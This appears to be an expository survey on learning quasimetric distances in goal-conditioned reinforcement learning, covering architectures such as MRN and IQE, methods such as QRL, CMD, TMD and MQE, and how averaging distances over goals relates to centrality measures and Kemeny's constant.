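The subscript + means that negative values count as 0. The functions φ and h are neural networks, and h outputs a list of numbers h_i. The largest decrease in any h_i from the first state to the second adds to the distance, while smaller decreases and all increases add nothing.

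The asymmetric part alone can represent any quasimetric on a finite set of states. For example, let h list a room's distances to A, B, C and D, so that h(A) = (0, 1, 2, 3) and h(D) = (1, 2, 3, 0). The differences from A to D are −1, −1, −1 and 3, and the largest is 3. The differences from D to A are 1, 1, 1 and −3, and the largest is 1. Both are the correct distances. In this construction a room's vector is its row in the table, so the average of its entries would give the room's outgoing closeness. A trained encoder can represent the same distances in other ways, so closeness may not be this easy to read out in practice.

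Liu and colleagues used the MRN as a critic trained with Q-learning, and it learned from less data than other architectures across 12 standard tasks. However, their goal encoder also takes the current state as input. The goal's embedding can therefore change as the agent moves, so the triangle inequality no longer applies to three fixed states, and the critic is less constrained than the MRN formula implies.

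*Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings* (Wang and Isola, 2022) introduced Interval Quasimetric Embeddings (IQE), which QRL uses. IQE splits the encoder's output into groups of coordinates. For each coordinate that increases from the first vector to the second, it marks the interval between the two values. The distance for a group is the total length its intervals cover, with overlaps counted once. If a group goes from (0, 1) to (2, 3), the intervals run from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3, so they cover a length of 3. In the other direction no coordinate increases, so the distance is 0. IQE then either adds up the group distances or takes a weighted average of their maximum and their mean. The second version can exactly represent any quasimetric on a finite set of points, provided that all the distances are finite.

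Wang and Isola also found a flaw in the original MRN, which squared the symmetric part. Squared distances can violate the triangle inequality. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. The formula above fixes this by removing the square.

One comparison of architectures used a graph of 685,230 web pages, where distance is the number of links to follow from one page to another. The mean squared error on discounted distances was 0.0011 for the better IQE variant, 0.0069 for the corrected MRN and 0.0176 for the best symmetric distance. An unconstrained network reached 0.0031, which beat the corrected MRN, so being a quasimetric did not by itself guarantee a better fit. Inner products of two encoders, the form of the original contrastive critic, did worst at 0.048. However, these errors measure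 how well each form fits distances, while a contrastive critic has to fit log probability ratios.

### Whether one height per state explains the asymmetry

If a hill caused all the asymmetry, each state would have a height, and going up would cost more than coming down by an amount that depended only on the two heights. Written out, there would be a function w with

$$d(x,y) - d(y,x) = w(y) - w(x)$$

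for every pair of states. This would be a direct answer to the question of goal-independent properties. The negative of the distance, which serves as the value, would split into

$$-d(s,g) = -m(s,g) + \tfrac{1}{2}w(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}w(g)$$

where m is the average of the distances in the two directions. The term ½w(s) does not depend on the goal, so a high starting position would be an advantage whatever the agent had to reach.

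Differences in height cannot explain the asymmetric distances in the four rooms. Each distance between A, B and C is the same in both directions, so these rooms would need the same height. But d(A, D) is 2 more than d(D, A), which would put D two units above A, while d(C, D) is 2 less than d(D, C), which would put D two units below C.

Mathematicians call a quasimetric weightable if such a function exists. *Cones of weighted quasi-metrics, weighted quasi-hypermetrics and of oriented cuts* (2012) notes that the weights are then unique up to an added constant, so only differences in height mean anything. The general condition, which *Hitting Time Quasi-metric and Its Forest Representation* (2018) calls the cyclic tour property, is that a round trip through any three states has the same length in both directions:

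$$d(x,y)+d(y,z)+d(z,x) = d(x,z)+d(z,y)+d(y,x)$$

Heights cancel around a loop, so the condition is necessary. It is also sufficient, because any reference state r gives a valid height w(x) = d(r, x) − d(x, r). The four rooms fail the condition, since the trip from A to C to D and back to A takes 4 steps and the reverse takes 8. The condition can fail with only three states. If three rooms are joined in a ring by one-way doors, a loop through all three takes 3 steps in one direction and 6 in the other. *Weakly weighted generalised quasi-metric spaces and semilattices* (2022) gives a three-point quasimetric that fails even a looser version of the definition.

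The behavioral distance can have a height where the optimal distance has none. In a row of three rooms with two-way doors, the optimal distances are symmetric, but an agent that picks doors at random needs 1 step from an end room to the middle and 3 steps on average to get back. *Hitting Time Quasi-metric and Its Forest Representation* describes such average travel times as weightable. For a random walk through two-way doors, the height measures how long the walker typically takes to find a room, so hard-to-find rooms are high and the central one is low. One-way doors can make these travel times unweightable too. In the four-room example, the random walker's round trip through A, C and D takes 10 steps on average in one direction and almost 17 in the other.

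A height can still explain part of the asymmetry. The least-squares heights for the four rooms' optimal distances are −½ for A, 0 for B and D, and ½ for C, and they account for a quarter of the squared asymmetry. Each room's height is the average distance into it minus the average distance out of it, which links height to the two kinds of closeness.

The MRN formula can represent the remaining asymmetry because it uses several altitudes. With only one, its asymmetric part would depend on a single number per state, and the whole distance would be weightable. Taking the largest of several descents lets different altitudes matter on different journeys, as they do between A and D and between C and D. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the asymmetry in a trained network a single altitude could explain. It could well explain most of the asymmetry where gravity is the main obstacle, and very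 little in a maze of one-way doors.

### Two changes to the objective

QRL learns local distances only from the transitions that the data contains. Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this constraint with one that applies at any point in space. If an agent can move in every direction at speed 1, moving straight along the best route must reduce the remaining distance by 1 per unit of time. The slope of the distance with respect to the agent's position is then 1 for every goal:

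$$\lVert \nabla_s\, d(s,g) \rVert = 1$$

This is the Eikonal equation, which also describes how a wavefront spreads. Training needs only random states and goals, without any recorded transitions.

The recovery theorem assumes that an agent can move equally fast in every direction. Such an agent can retrace any route in the same time, so the true distance is symmetric, and the theorem covers only cases that don't need a quasimetric. It also assumes a convex region, which excludes a maze with walls. Giammarino and Qureshi acknowledge that the equal-speed assumption is restrictive, but argue that the constraint still works in practice, partly because a policy only needs distances that are correct up to scale.

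Their best version is hierarchical. It learns the quasimetric over a simplified state, such as the agent's coordinates, and uses it to choose intermediate goals, while a separate controller learns to reach them. In a giant maze with a simulated four-legged robot, it reached 59% of its goals. The Eikonal version without the simplified state reached 8%, and QRL reached none. When the data consisted of short runs that the agent had to combine, the success rates were 47%, 0% and 0%. For a simple moving point, success rates were closer, but QRL's agents spent 46% to 85% of their time touching walls, compared with 5% to 36% for the hierarchical agents.

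The Eikonal constraint alone probably explains little of the improvement in the robot mazes, since the version without the simplified state did about as well there as QRL with a hierarchical policy. A quasimetric restricted to coordinates could encode which parts of a maze are central, but not whether a robot has more control when standing than when fallen over.

Results were weaker when the agent had to handle objects. It succeeded in moving a single cube 12% of the time, compared with 32% for contrastive learning. In a scene with several objects, however, the hierarchical method succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 35% for contrastive learning. Giammarino and Qureshi attribute the difficulty to contact, which changes the distance abruptly and so conflicts with a constraint on its slope.

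Steccanella, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Minimum Action Distance*, kept the same target as QRL but used more of each recorded run. The minimum action distance is the smallest number of actions needed to get from one state to another. It equals the optimal distance in a deterministic world, but when chance plays a role it is a lower bound on how long the journey will take. Repeating QRL's argument, they prove that this distance is the largest function that obeys the triangle inequality and assigns at most 1 to each transition.

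Their main method, MadDist, compares states that are any number of steps apart in a run, so a single run provides many upper limits on distance. Its loss has three parts. The first pulls the learned distance towards the number of steps between the two states, measuring the error as a proportion of that number. The second pushes random pairs apart, and the third adds a penalty when the learned distance exceeds the recorded number of steps. If half of the recorded journeys between two rooms took 2 steps and half took 4, the first part alone would give a distance of 2.4, below the average of 3, because errors on short journeys count for more. The third part brings it closer to 2. The loss therefore favors short routes, but the policy that collected the data can still have some influence on the learned distance.

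Steccanella and colleagues tested the distances with a simple planner that tried random action sequences in the true simulator and kept the one that ended closest to the goal. This avoids a problem with most comparisons, where success depends on the policy as well as the distances. From random exploration with the four-legged robot, MadDist succeeded 80% of the time and QRL 49%. On the medium point maze with short runs, the figures were 100% and 81%. A similar quasimetric trained with an older loss reached only 51% there, so the architecture alone does not explain the gain. A variant of MadDist that learned partly from its own estimates generally did worse than QRL.

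QRL's success rate on the giant point maze with short runs differed between the two papers. It was 95% with the planner and the true simulator, but 51% with a learned policy in Giammarino and Qureshi's experiments. The training setups were different, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they are some evidence that a network can learn distances well while the agent's policy uses them poorly.

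## Distances in worlds with chance

QRL's recovery theorem assumes that an action always has the same result, and much of the field still makes that assumption. *Transitive RL* (2025) makes it and cites six earlier papers that did the same. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) replaces QRL's constraints with more detailed ones but also assumes deterministic transitions.

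When the assumption fails, QRL underestimates distances. Suppose the door from C to D sticks and opens on only one attempt in ten. An agent in C needs 10 attempts on average to get through. But some recorded runs will contain the step from C to D, and QRL requires the distance for every recorded step to be at most 1. It therefore learns a distance of 1, which would be correct only if the agent could make the door open on the first attempt.

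### Arriving late and never arriving

The obvious fix is to use the expected number of steps under the best policy for the goal, which gives the correct 10 for the sticky door. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) uses this distance and treats it as a quasimetric. That seems right, since the waypoint argument also works for expected times. Myers and colleagues motivate their 2024 paper by saying that earlier temporal distances violate the triangle inequality when outcomes are random. This may be true of other distances, but the problem with the expected time under the best policy is that it assumes the agent always arrives.

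Suppose an agent can take a shortcut that reaches the goal in one step half the time and otherwise drops it into a pit it can't leave. It can also take a path that needs 20 steps and ends in the pit only 10% of the time. The expected number of steps to the goal is infinite for both, so using it as the distance gives no reason to prefer either. Averaging over only the runs that reach the goal gives 1 step for the shortcut and 20 for the path, which favors the option that fails five times as often. *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Akella, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a conflict between maximizing the chance of reaching the goal and minimizing the expected number of steps.

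Discounting combines the two aims. The score is the average of γ^H, where H is the number of steps until the agent first reaches the goal, and runs that never arrive count as 0. With γ = 0.99, the path scores 0.74 and the shortcut 0.50, so the path is better. A high score also guarantees a reasonable chance of arriving soon, because the chance of arriving within n steps is at least the score minus γ^(n+1), as *SUN* (2026) proves. For the path, this guarantees at least a 37% chance of arriving within 99 steps. The bound holds in any environment, but it is loose here, since the true chance is 90% within 20 steps.

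The discount factor now determines how much delay the agent should accept to avoid a given risk. At γ = 0.99, halving the chance of arriving lowers the score as much as adding 69 steps. At γ = 0.9, it lowers the score by the equivalent of fewer than 7 steps, and the same calculation favors the shortcut. Averaging powers of γ also rewards variability. At γ = 0.99, a route that takes either 10 or 100 steps with equal probability scores as well as one that always takes 45, even though it averages 55. Someone who dislikes uncertainty might want variability penalized instead.

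### The successor distance

Myers and colleagues derived their distance from the contrastive critic. If we leave out the action for now, the critic's optimal score is log p(g | s) − log p(g). The negative of this score resembles a distance but isn't a quasimetric, because the distance from a state to itself is not 0. For the agent that picks doors at random in the original four rooms, with γ = 0.5, the distance from B to itself would be −0.45, and from D to itself −1.63.

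The remedy is to subtract the goal's distance to itself from every distance to that goal. The p(g) terms cancel, which leaves the successor distance:

$$d_{\mathrm{SD}}(s,g) = \min_{\pi}\; \log\frac{p^{\pi}_{\gamma}(g\mid g)}{p^{\pi}_{\gamma}(g\mid s)}$$

The numerator is the discounted occupancy of g when the agent starts in g, and the denominator is the discounted occupancy of g when the agent starts in s.

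To see why this ratio measures time, consider a run from s that reaches g after H steps. Before step H it contributes nothing to the occupancy of g. From then on it behaves like a run that started in g, except that every later visit counts for less by a factor of γ to the power H. Averaging over runs gives

$$p^{\pi}_{\gamma}(g\mid s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{H}\big]\; p^{\pi}_{\gamma}(g\mid g)$$

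The successor distance is therefore −log E[γ^H] under the policy that maximizes this average. How long the agent stays at g after arriving does not matter, because it affects both occupancies equally. If every outcome is certain, the distance is the smallest number of steps times log(1/γ), so dividing by log(1/γ) converts it to steps. With γ = 0.99, the distance is 9.6 steps through the sticky door, 70 by the shortcut and 30 by the path.

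The triangle inequality follows from multiplying these averages. An agent can follow the best policy for a waypoint w until it arrives, then switch to the best policy for g. The times from s to w and from w to g add, so their powers of γ multiply. What happens after the agent reaches w doesn't depend on how it got there, so the average for the whole journey is at least the product of the averages for the two legs. It can be larger if the agent happens to pass through g on the way to w. The best policy for g does at least as well as this combined policy. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum and gives d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g). The combined policy needs memory of whether the agent has visited w, but for a single fixed goal some policy without memory is always as good.

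Myers and colleagues give a small example in which the inequality is far from tight. State 1 leads to state 2 or state 3, each with probability one half, and both lead to state 4. The distance from 1 to 4 is 2 steps. The distance from 1 to 2 is 1 step plus log 2, because the process misses state 2 half the time and cannot come back. At γ = 0.99 the log 2 term adds 69 steps, so state 2 is 70 steps away even though the process reaches it in one step half the time. The distance therefore depends on how reliably an agent can reach a state as well as how quickly. A state in which actions have unreliable effects will be far from many others, so closeness and control are harder to separate in worlds with chance than in the original four rooms.

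The proof requires a discrete set of states. The distance from one state to another is infinite if the second cannot be reached from the first, so a single inescapable pit makes an ordinary average of distances infinite.

### Contrastive Metric Distillation and its number for each state

The same paper introduced two ways to learn the distance, under the name Contrastive Metric Distillation (CMD). The one-step version writes the critic as

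$$f(s,a,g) = c(g) - d(s,a,g)$$

where c is an ordinary network that takes only the goal, and d is an MRN, the network from the previous section that can represent only quasimetrics. Training uses the symmetrized contrastive loss, which determines the score up to a constant. Adding log p(g | g) to the optimal score and subtracting it again gives both parts:

$$\log\frac{p(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p(g\mid g)}{p(g)}}_{c(g)} \;-\; \underbrace{\log\frac{p(g\mid g)}{p(g\mid s,a)}}_{d(s,a,g)}$$

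The critic needs c(g) because −d can never be positive, while the log ratio is positive whenever an action makes g more likely than usual. Some of the paper's equations have a reversed sign or lack a logarithm, so the signs here follow from the definition of the distance.

So, up to a constant, c(g) is the logarithm of the ratio of how likely an agent is to be in g if it started there to how common g is in the data. It is a learned number for each state g that doesn't depend on the agent's current state or action. These are its values for the random walker in the original four rooms, with γ = 0.5 and the constant set to 0.

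| Room | p(g) | p(g given a start in g) | c(g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.55 | 1.01 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.51 | 1.63 |

B, the room the walker finds most easily, has the lowest value, and D has the highest. This isn't a coincidence. The frequency p(g) is the average of p(g | s) over the starting states in the data, and p(g | s) is p(g | g) times e to the power −d(s, g). Substituting gives

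$$c(g) = -\log \sum_{s} p(s)\, e^{-d(s,g)}$$

So c(g) summarizes the distances to g from all the states where the data starts, with nearby states counting the most. It is a form of incoming closeness, with low values for states that are easy to reach. It depends on the agent that collected the data as well as on the map, because the agent affects both the distances and the weights p(s). The formula is exact if a single policy without memory collected the data, and only approximate if the agent was pursuing different goals in different episodes.

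A trained network might not match the formula closely. If we added 5 to c(g) and to every distance into g from elsewhere, almost all the scores would stay the same and the triangle inequality would still hold. The requirement that g be at distance 0 from itself prevents this, but a violation raises the loss only on pairs whose future state is the current one. With γ = 0.99, these pairs are only about 1% of the positive examples, unless the agent often stays where it is. The network's limited flexibility may also help determine how the scores are split between c(g) and the distances.

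After training, the agent discards c(g), which cannot affect the choice between actions, and uses d alone.

The two-step version first trains an ordinary contrastive critic. It then trains a quasimetric network to match f(g, a, g) − f(s, a, g), in which anything that depends only on the goal cancels. This version can start from existing contrastive features and doesn't require a separate network for c(g).

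The successor distance is defined as a minimum over policies, but both versions of CMD estimate the distance under the policy that collected the data, as contrastive learning generally does.

The 2024 experiments nevertheless favored CMD. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the data contained four types of run, and some states could be reached from others only by combining them. CMD reached about 80% of randomly chosen goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. In AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze, the one-step version of CMD scored 68.0% on the large-play dataset, compared with 52.9% for QRL and 48.6% for contrastive learning. Its lead over QRL was much smaller on the medium-play dataset, at 78.0% to 76.5%. Contrastive learning uses the same loss as CMD, so that comparison is fairly good evidence that the quasimetric network helps. Myers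 and colleagues interpret the lead over QRL as evidence that a distance that handles chance helps too, but QRL also uses a different training objective, which could explain the lead equally well.

### Turning the behavioral distance into the optimal one

Temporal Metric Distillation (TMD), which Myers and colleagues introduced in their 2025 paper, starts from the same behavioral estimate and adds constraints that pull it towards the optimal distance. It learns distances between states and also between states and state-action pairs. We can think of a pair (s, a) as the moment when the agent has chosen an action but the world has not yet responded. The constraints are

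- the triangle inequality, which the MRN guarantees;
- action invariance, d(s, (s, a)) = 0, which means that choosing an action costs nothing;
- temporal consistency, which relates the distance after a choice to the distances from the states that may follow:

$$e^{-d((s,a),g)} = \gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{-d(s',g)}\big]$$

The random walker shows how these constraints work together. With γ = 0.5 and distances in steps, its behavioral distance from B to C is 1.8, because it takes the wrong door half of the time. The distance to C after choosing the right door in B is only 1. Action invariance sets the distance from B to that choice to 0, so the triangle inequality limits the distance from B to C to 0 + 1, reducing it from 1.8 to 1. Temporal consistency then spreads the correction to states further from the goal. A's only door leads to B, so the distance from A to C falls from 2.8 to 2.

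Standard Q-learning gets the optimal distance by explicitly taking the best action at each step. TMD gets the same effect from geometry, because a state can be no farther from the goal than it is after choosing any available action. TMD accounts for the world's response only by averaging over the possible outcomes. For the sticky door, the average includes both the 0.1 chance that it opens and the 0.9 chance that it doesn't, which gives the correct distance of 9.6 steps at γ = 0.99. QRL learned a distance of 1 because it has no such average.

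Myers and colleagues prove that applying the constraints repeatedly to the behavioral distance leads to the optimal successor distance. The proof needs data that cover every state and action, and a table or network that can satisfy the constraints exactly. They represent the triangle inequality as path relaxation, which replaces each distance with the shortest total through any one waypoint. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) reuses this argument for teams, with a separate successor distance for each agent.

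TMD minimizes the backward contrastive loss together with penalties for violating action invariance and temporal consistency. The weight of these penalties is 0.01 in medium-sized locomotion tasks and 0.1 elsewhere. In theory the penalties should gradually come to dominate the contrastive loss, but their weight stays constant in the experiments, so the trained distance is probably a compromise between the behavioral and the optimal one. TMD has no separate c(g) because a term that depends only on the goal does not affect the backward loss, so the critic can be −d.

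The most relevant tests are OGBench's mazes with random teleporters. OGBench is a standard collection of goal-reaching tasks with fixed datasets. The table gives success rates in percent. GCIVL learns values from single steps, and imitation copies the actions in the data.

| Method | Point maze, short runs | Four-legged robot, exploratory data | Four-legged robot from images, short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
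| TMD | 29.3 | 49.6 | 38.5 |
| CMD | 15.7 | 0.2 | 36.0 |
| Contrastive learning | 4.1 | 19.5 | 31.7 |
| QRL | 8.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| GCIVL | 44.4 | 32.0 | 1.4 |
| Imitation | 31.5 | 2.4 | 31.8 |

TMD did much better than QRL in all three mazes, as the theory predicts. But in the point maze it did worse than GCIVL and slightly worse than imitation, neither of which uses a quasimetric. Handling chance correctly is evidently not enough to make a method the best in a random environment. TMD also helped in mazes without teleporters. In a large maze where a simulated humanoid had to combine short runs, it succeeded 23.0% of the time with TMD, compared with 9.3% with CMD and 4.0% with contrastive learning.

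In the point maze, success fell from 29.3% to 18.5% without the temporal consistency part of the loss, to 13.3% without action invariance, and to 9.8% without the contrastive loss. The last result fits the theory somewhat poorly, because there the contrastive loss only provides the starting point. The network may keep relying on the contrastive loss for long distances because information from distant goals travels too slowly through constraints on single steps.

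### Longer steps between waypoints

Multistep quasimetric estimation, or MQE, fits this explanation. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* drops the contrastive loss and extends temporal consistency over many steps. For a recorded state and action, MQE picks a waypoint w that the same run reached k steps later, and trains the network towards

$$e^{-d((s,a),g)} = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{k}\, e^{-d(w,g)}\big]$$

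In tasks with numerical states, the waypoint is the next state with probability 0.2. Otherwise it is k steps ahead, where k comes from a geometric distribution with an average of about 20 steps, and it never lies beyond the run's own goal. MQE keeps the quasimetric network and action invariance, but it enforces action invariance with a gentler penalty because the usual one can pull all the vectors to zero, which makes every distance zero.

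The longer steps weaken the theoretical guarantee. The agent in the data chose the actions between the current state and the waypoint, and it may have taken a detour. The estimate therefore retains some of the behavioral distance even after action invariance and the triangle inequality have shortened it. For a finite table in which the data cover every state and action, the corresponding theorem guarantees only that the resulting policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data. TMD's stronger theorem guarantees the optimal distance.

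The benchmark results, however, favor MQE over TMD. Across 19 OGBench datasets, two of them from a new maze that can take up to 4,000 steps to cross, MQE had an average success rate of 36.3%, followed by HIQL, a hierarchical method, at 18.7%. TMD averaged 13.0%. In the largest four-legged robot maze, with training runs of only 4 meters, MQE reached 27.6% of its goals and no other method reached more than 0.5%. For the humanoid in a giant maze with short training runs, MQE succeeded 26.5% of the time. The paper calls this a tenfold improvement over earlier methods, but it reports 6.3% for TMD, so fourfold is more accurate. HIQL was clearly better at most image-based manipulation tasks, including a puzzle that it solved 60.1% of the time and MQE solved 17.9% of the time.

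In the humanoid maze, success fell to 0% when the waypoint was always the next state and to 1.7% when it was always 50 steps ahead. Leaving out action invariance or replacing it with one of the alternatives gave success rates between 7.9% and 11.3%. The best results thus came from combining a partly behavioral estimate over medium distances with constraints that can shorten it.

MQE also worked on a real robot arm after training only on single tasks, such as putting one object on a plate. It moved two objects in sequence in 10 of 15 attempts, compared with 6 for the best alternative, but moved four objects in only 2. It opened a drawer and put an object inside in 5 of 15 attempts, while the best alternative did so once.

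*Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) says that MQE generalizes well to longer tasks but can be sensitive to a wrong assumption about the quasimetric structure. MQE averages e to the power −d, as TMD does, although the paper's summary describes it as averaging the distances from the waypoints. Averaging e to the power −d should let MQE handle chance correctly, but this is untested because none of the 19 datasets includes the random teleporters.

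## What averaging over goals reveals about a state

All the methods described so far estimate something about pairs of states. To score a single state, we have to average over goals or starting points. The score depends so much on which distance we average and how we weight the goals that room D can rank as the best of the four rooms or the worst.

### Closeness from optimal distances

These are the averages of the optimal distances in the four rooms, leaving out each room's distance to itself.

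| Room | Mean distance out | Mean distance in | Mean round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| B | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| C | 1.33 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| D | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

C is a good room to start from because it has doors to both B and D, but it is hard to reach because the only way in is from B. A is the opposite, with two doors leading in and one leading out. B is the best room for round trips, although C is just as good to start from and A is just as easy to reach.

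Network researchers call scores like these centrality measures. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, trace closeness to Alex Bavelas, who studied communication within groups in the late 1940s and defined closeness as one divided by the total distance. For directed networks, Boldi and Vigna use the distances into a node. This makes sense for ranking web pages, but an agent about to receive a goal needs the distances out of a node. Their formula, applied unchanged to the four rooms, would rank C joint last, although C is one of the two best rooms to start from.

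We can estimate a state's outgoing closeness from a trained network by averaging the predicted distances from that state to a sample of goals. QRL's relaxed theorem allows the distances to be too long by a common factor, which would not affect the ranking. But sampling is less reliable for one-way distances than for symmetric ones. In *Computing Classic Closeness Centrality, at Scale*, Cohen, Delling and colleagues (2014) guarantee the accuracy of their estimates only for undirected networks and for round trips in directed ones. Their method for one-way distances has no worst-case guarantee.

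The triangle inequality limits how abruptly the score can change between states. An agent at s can always go to another state s′ first, so the mean distance from s is at most d(s, s′) plus the mean distance from s′, if we count each state's distance to itself as 0. The mean distances of two states that are one step apart in both directions therefore differ by at most 1. Going through a one-way door can raise the mean distance by more, up to the length of the way back, so outgoing closeness can drop sharply only where a step is hard to undo.

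Unreachable states also distort the average. Suppose D's door led down to a cellar with no exit instead of back to A. D's mean distance to the other rooms would be infinite. The usual fix is to average only over reachable goals, but D could then reach only the cellar, one step away, so its mean distance of 1 would be the lowest of all. Boldi and Vigna describe the same bias for incoming distances. They recommend harmonic centrality, which adds up 1/d and counts unreachable states as 0. D would then score 1, and B would score 2.83. Methods like QRL keep pushing unreachable pairs apart during training, so a plain average of their distances could partly reflect how long training lasted.

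Another option is decay centrality. *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (2020) defines it so that a state at distance k contributes aᵏ, for some a between 0 and 1. If a is the discount factor γ, each contribution equals the optimal discounted value of reaching that state, for an agent that earns 1 on first arrival. Averaging these optimal values over all other states as goals therefore gives decay centrality, up to a constant factor.

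All these formulas agree in the four rooms. B and C each have two rooms one step away and one room two steps away, so any score that depends only on a room's list of distances is the same for both. The formulas can disagree on larger graphs. *Closeness Centrality via the Condorcet Principle* (2021) shows a graph in which closeness, harmonic centrality, decay centrality and a version based on random walks each rank a different node first.

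Goals may also differ in how often they occur. If we weight them by how often the random walker visits each room (30% for A, 40% for B, 20% for C and 10% for D), the mean optimal distance from each room to a goal is 1.1 for A, 0.7 for B, 1.1 for C and 1.7 for D. B is now clearly the best room and D the worst. The map hasn't changed, but the walker spends a lot of time in B and its neighbors, so an agent in B has less far to go to a typical goal.

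### Why the score can vanish for behavioral distances

Now suppose we average the walker's own travel times instead of the shortest ones. A network that learned behavioral distances from the walker's data would encode these times, measured in steps.

| From | to A | to B | to C | to D | Mean, equal weights | Mean, weighted by visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 4.67 | 2.1 |
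| B | 2.33 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 4.44 | 2.1 |
| C | 2.67 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3.22 | 2.1 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2.67 | 2.1 |

The last column is no coincidence. If the goal is a random state, chosen according to how often the walker visits each one, the expected time to reach it is the same from everywhere:

$$\sum_g p(g)\,h(s,g) = K \quad\text{for every starting state } s$$

Here h(s, g) is the average number of steps from s to g, and p(g) is the long-run share of time the walker spends in g. Textbooks call this the random target lemma, and K is Kemeny's constant. *Kemeny's Function for Markov Chains and Markov Renewal Processes* (2018) traces it to a 1960 book by Kemeny and Snell. The lemma holds for any finite Markov chain (a random process whose next state depends only on the current one) if every state can eventually reach every other.

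*Why is Kemeny's constant a constant?* (2017) gives a short proof. It is easiest to follow if a walker that starts at its goal g has to leave and come back, which takes 1/p(g) steps on average. The walker's next step adds 1 to the count. If it lands on g, the walker avoids the 1/p(g) steps it would otherwise need to return there. Since g is the goal with probability p(g), the walker avoids p(g) × 1/p(g) = 1 step on average, wherever it lands. This cancels the step it took, so each state's score is the average score of the states that can come next. A state with the highest score can therefore lead only to states with the same score, and the walk eventually reaches every state, so all the scores are equal. Peter Doyle thought of this last step in 1983, according to an account quoted in *The Role of Kemeny's Constant in Properties of Markov Chains* (2012).

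Including return trips raises the constant for the four rooms from 2.1 to 3.1. The increase is always exactly 1, because the return trip to the starting state contributes p(g) × 1/p(g).

With equal weights, D ranks as the best room to start from mainly because an agent that starts there has already found it, rather than because of D's position. D is the hardest room for the walker to find, taking 5 to 9 steps from elsewhere. Weighting goals by how often the walker visits them would count the advantage of starting in D much less.

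Even visit weights no longer give every state the same score if we exclude each state as its own goal, which is easy to do in code. Each score is then 2.1/(1 − p(s)), or 3.0, 3.5, 2.6 and 2.3 for the four rooms, so the rooms the walker visits least get the lowest scores. A researcher who found this pattern in a trained network might mistake it for a property of the map.

The lemma applies to an agent that ignores goals. It does not apply to optimal distances, because each column of their table comes from a different policy, the best one for that goal. The visit-weighted average should therefore vary little across states for a goal-conditioned agent that behaves almost the same way for every goal, but it can vary a lot for an agent that is good at reaching each goal.

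Averages over starting points do differ between rooms. The random walker takes an average of 1.67 steps to find B from the other rooms, 2 to find A, 4 to find C and 7.33 to find D. Its travel times therefore indicate which rooms are easy to find, even though no starting room gives it an advantage in reaching a typical goal.

### Row and column sums of occupancy

Discounted occupancy shows the same contrast more simply. Here are the random walker's occupancies with γ = 0.5, in units of 1/51 to avoid rounding.

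| From | A | B | C | D | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 51 |
| B | 9 | 32 | 8 | 2 | 51 |
| C | 6 | 10 | 28 | 7 | 51 |
| D | 15 | 8 | 2 | 26 | 51 |
| Column sum | 60 | 66 | 42 | 36 | |

Each row sums to 51/51 = 1 because the agent has to be somewhere at the random stopping time. Summing occupancy over all goals therefore gives no information about the starting state. The same is true of pooled data from a goal-conditioned agent, since a mixture of probability distributions still sums to 1.

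*Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) describes the same table without the factor 1 − γ and calls it the successor state matrix. Each column gives the values of the starting states when the only reward is in that column's state. For a fixed policy, values add up when rewards do, so the sum of all the columns gives the values when every state has the same reward. These values are equal for all starting states.

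The column sums differ. If the agent starts in each room equally often, the average occupancies of A, B, C and D are 0.29, 0.32, 0.21 and 0.18. These averages are a version of PageRank, the centrality measure Google's founders introduced for their search engine. PageRank can be seen as the share of time a surfer spends on each page if they follow a random link with probability γ and otherwise jump to a random page. *SR-Reward* (2025) derives the general rule that averaging the rows over a distribution of starting states gives the agent's overall occupancy. If the starting states follow the random walker's own visit frequencies, the column averages equal those frequencies.

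*Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) shows that PageRank and the successor representation are the same up to a normalizing factor when the surfer can favor some pages in its jumps. The paper equates those preferences with a reward function. Direction matters to this comparison on a map with one-way doors, because an agent's value adds up rewards along the routes out of a state, while PageRank adds up visits along the routes into it. The column sums measure how easy a room is to reach, but give little information about where an agent could go from there.

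### Two averages of the contrastive critic

A contrastive critic learns logarithms of occupancy ratios. Its optimal score is log p(g | s, a) − log p(g), plus any goal-independent term that the loss does not determine. Averaging logarithms differs from averaging the ratios, so the average over goals can vary between states even though every row of occupancies has the same sum.

One natural average is over typical goals, drawn from the data as a whole:

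$$\sum_g p(g)\,f^*(s,a,g) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(g)\,\big\|\,p(g\mid s,a)\big)$$

Another is over the futures that actually follow the state and action:

$$\sum_g p(g\mid s,a)\,f^*(s,a,g) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(g\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,p(g)\big)$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, weighted by the first distribution. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Both equations follow mathematically from the formula for the optimal critic, not from measurements of trained networks.

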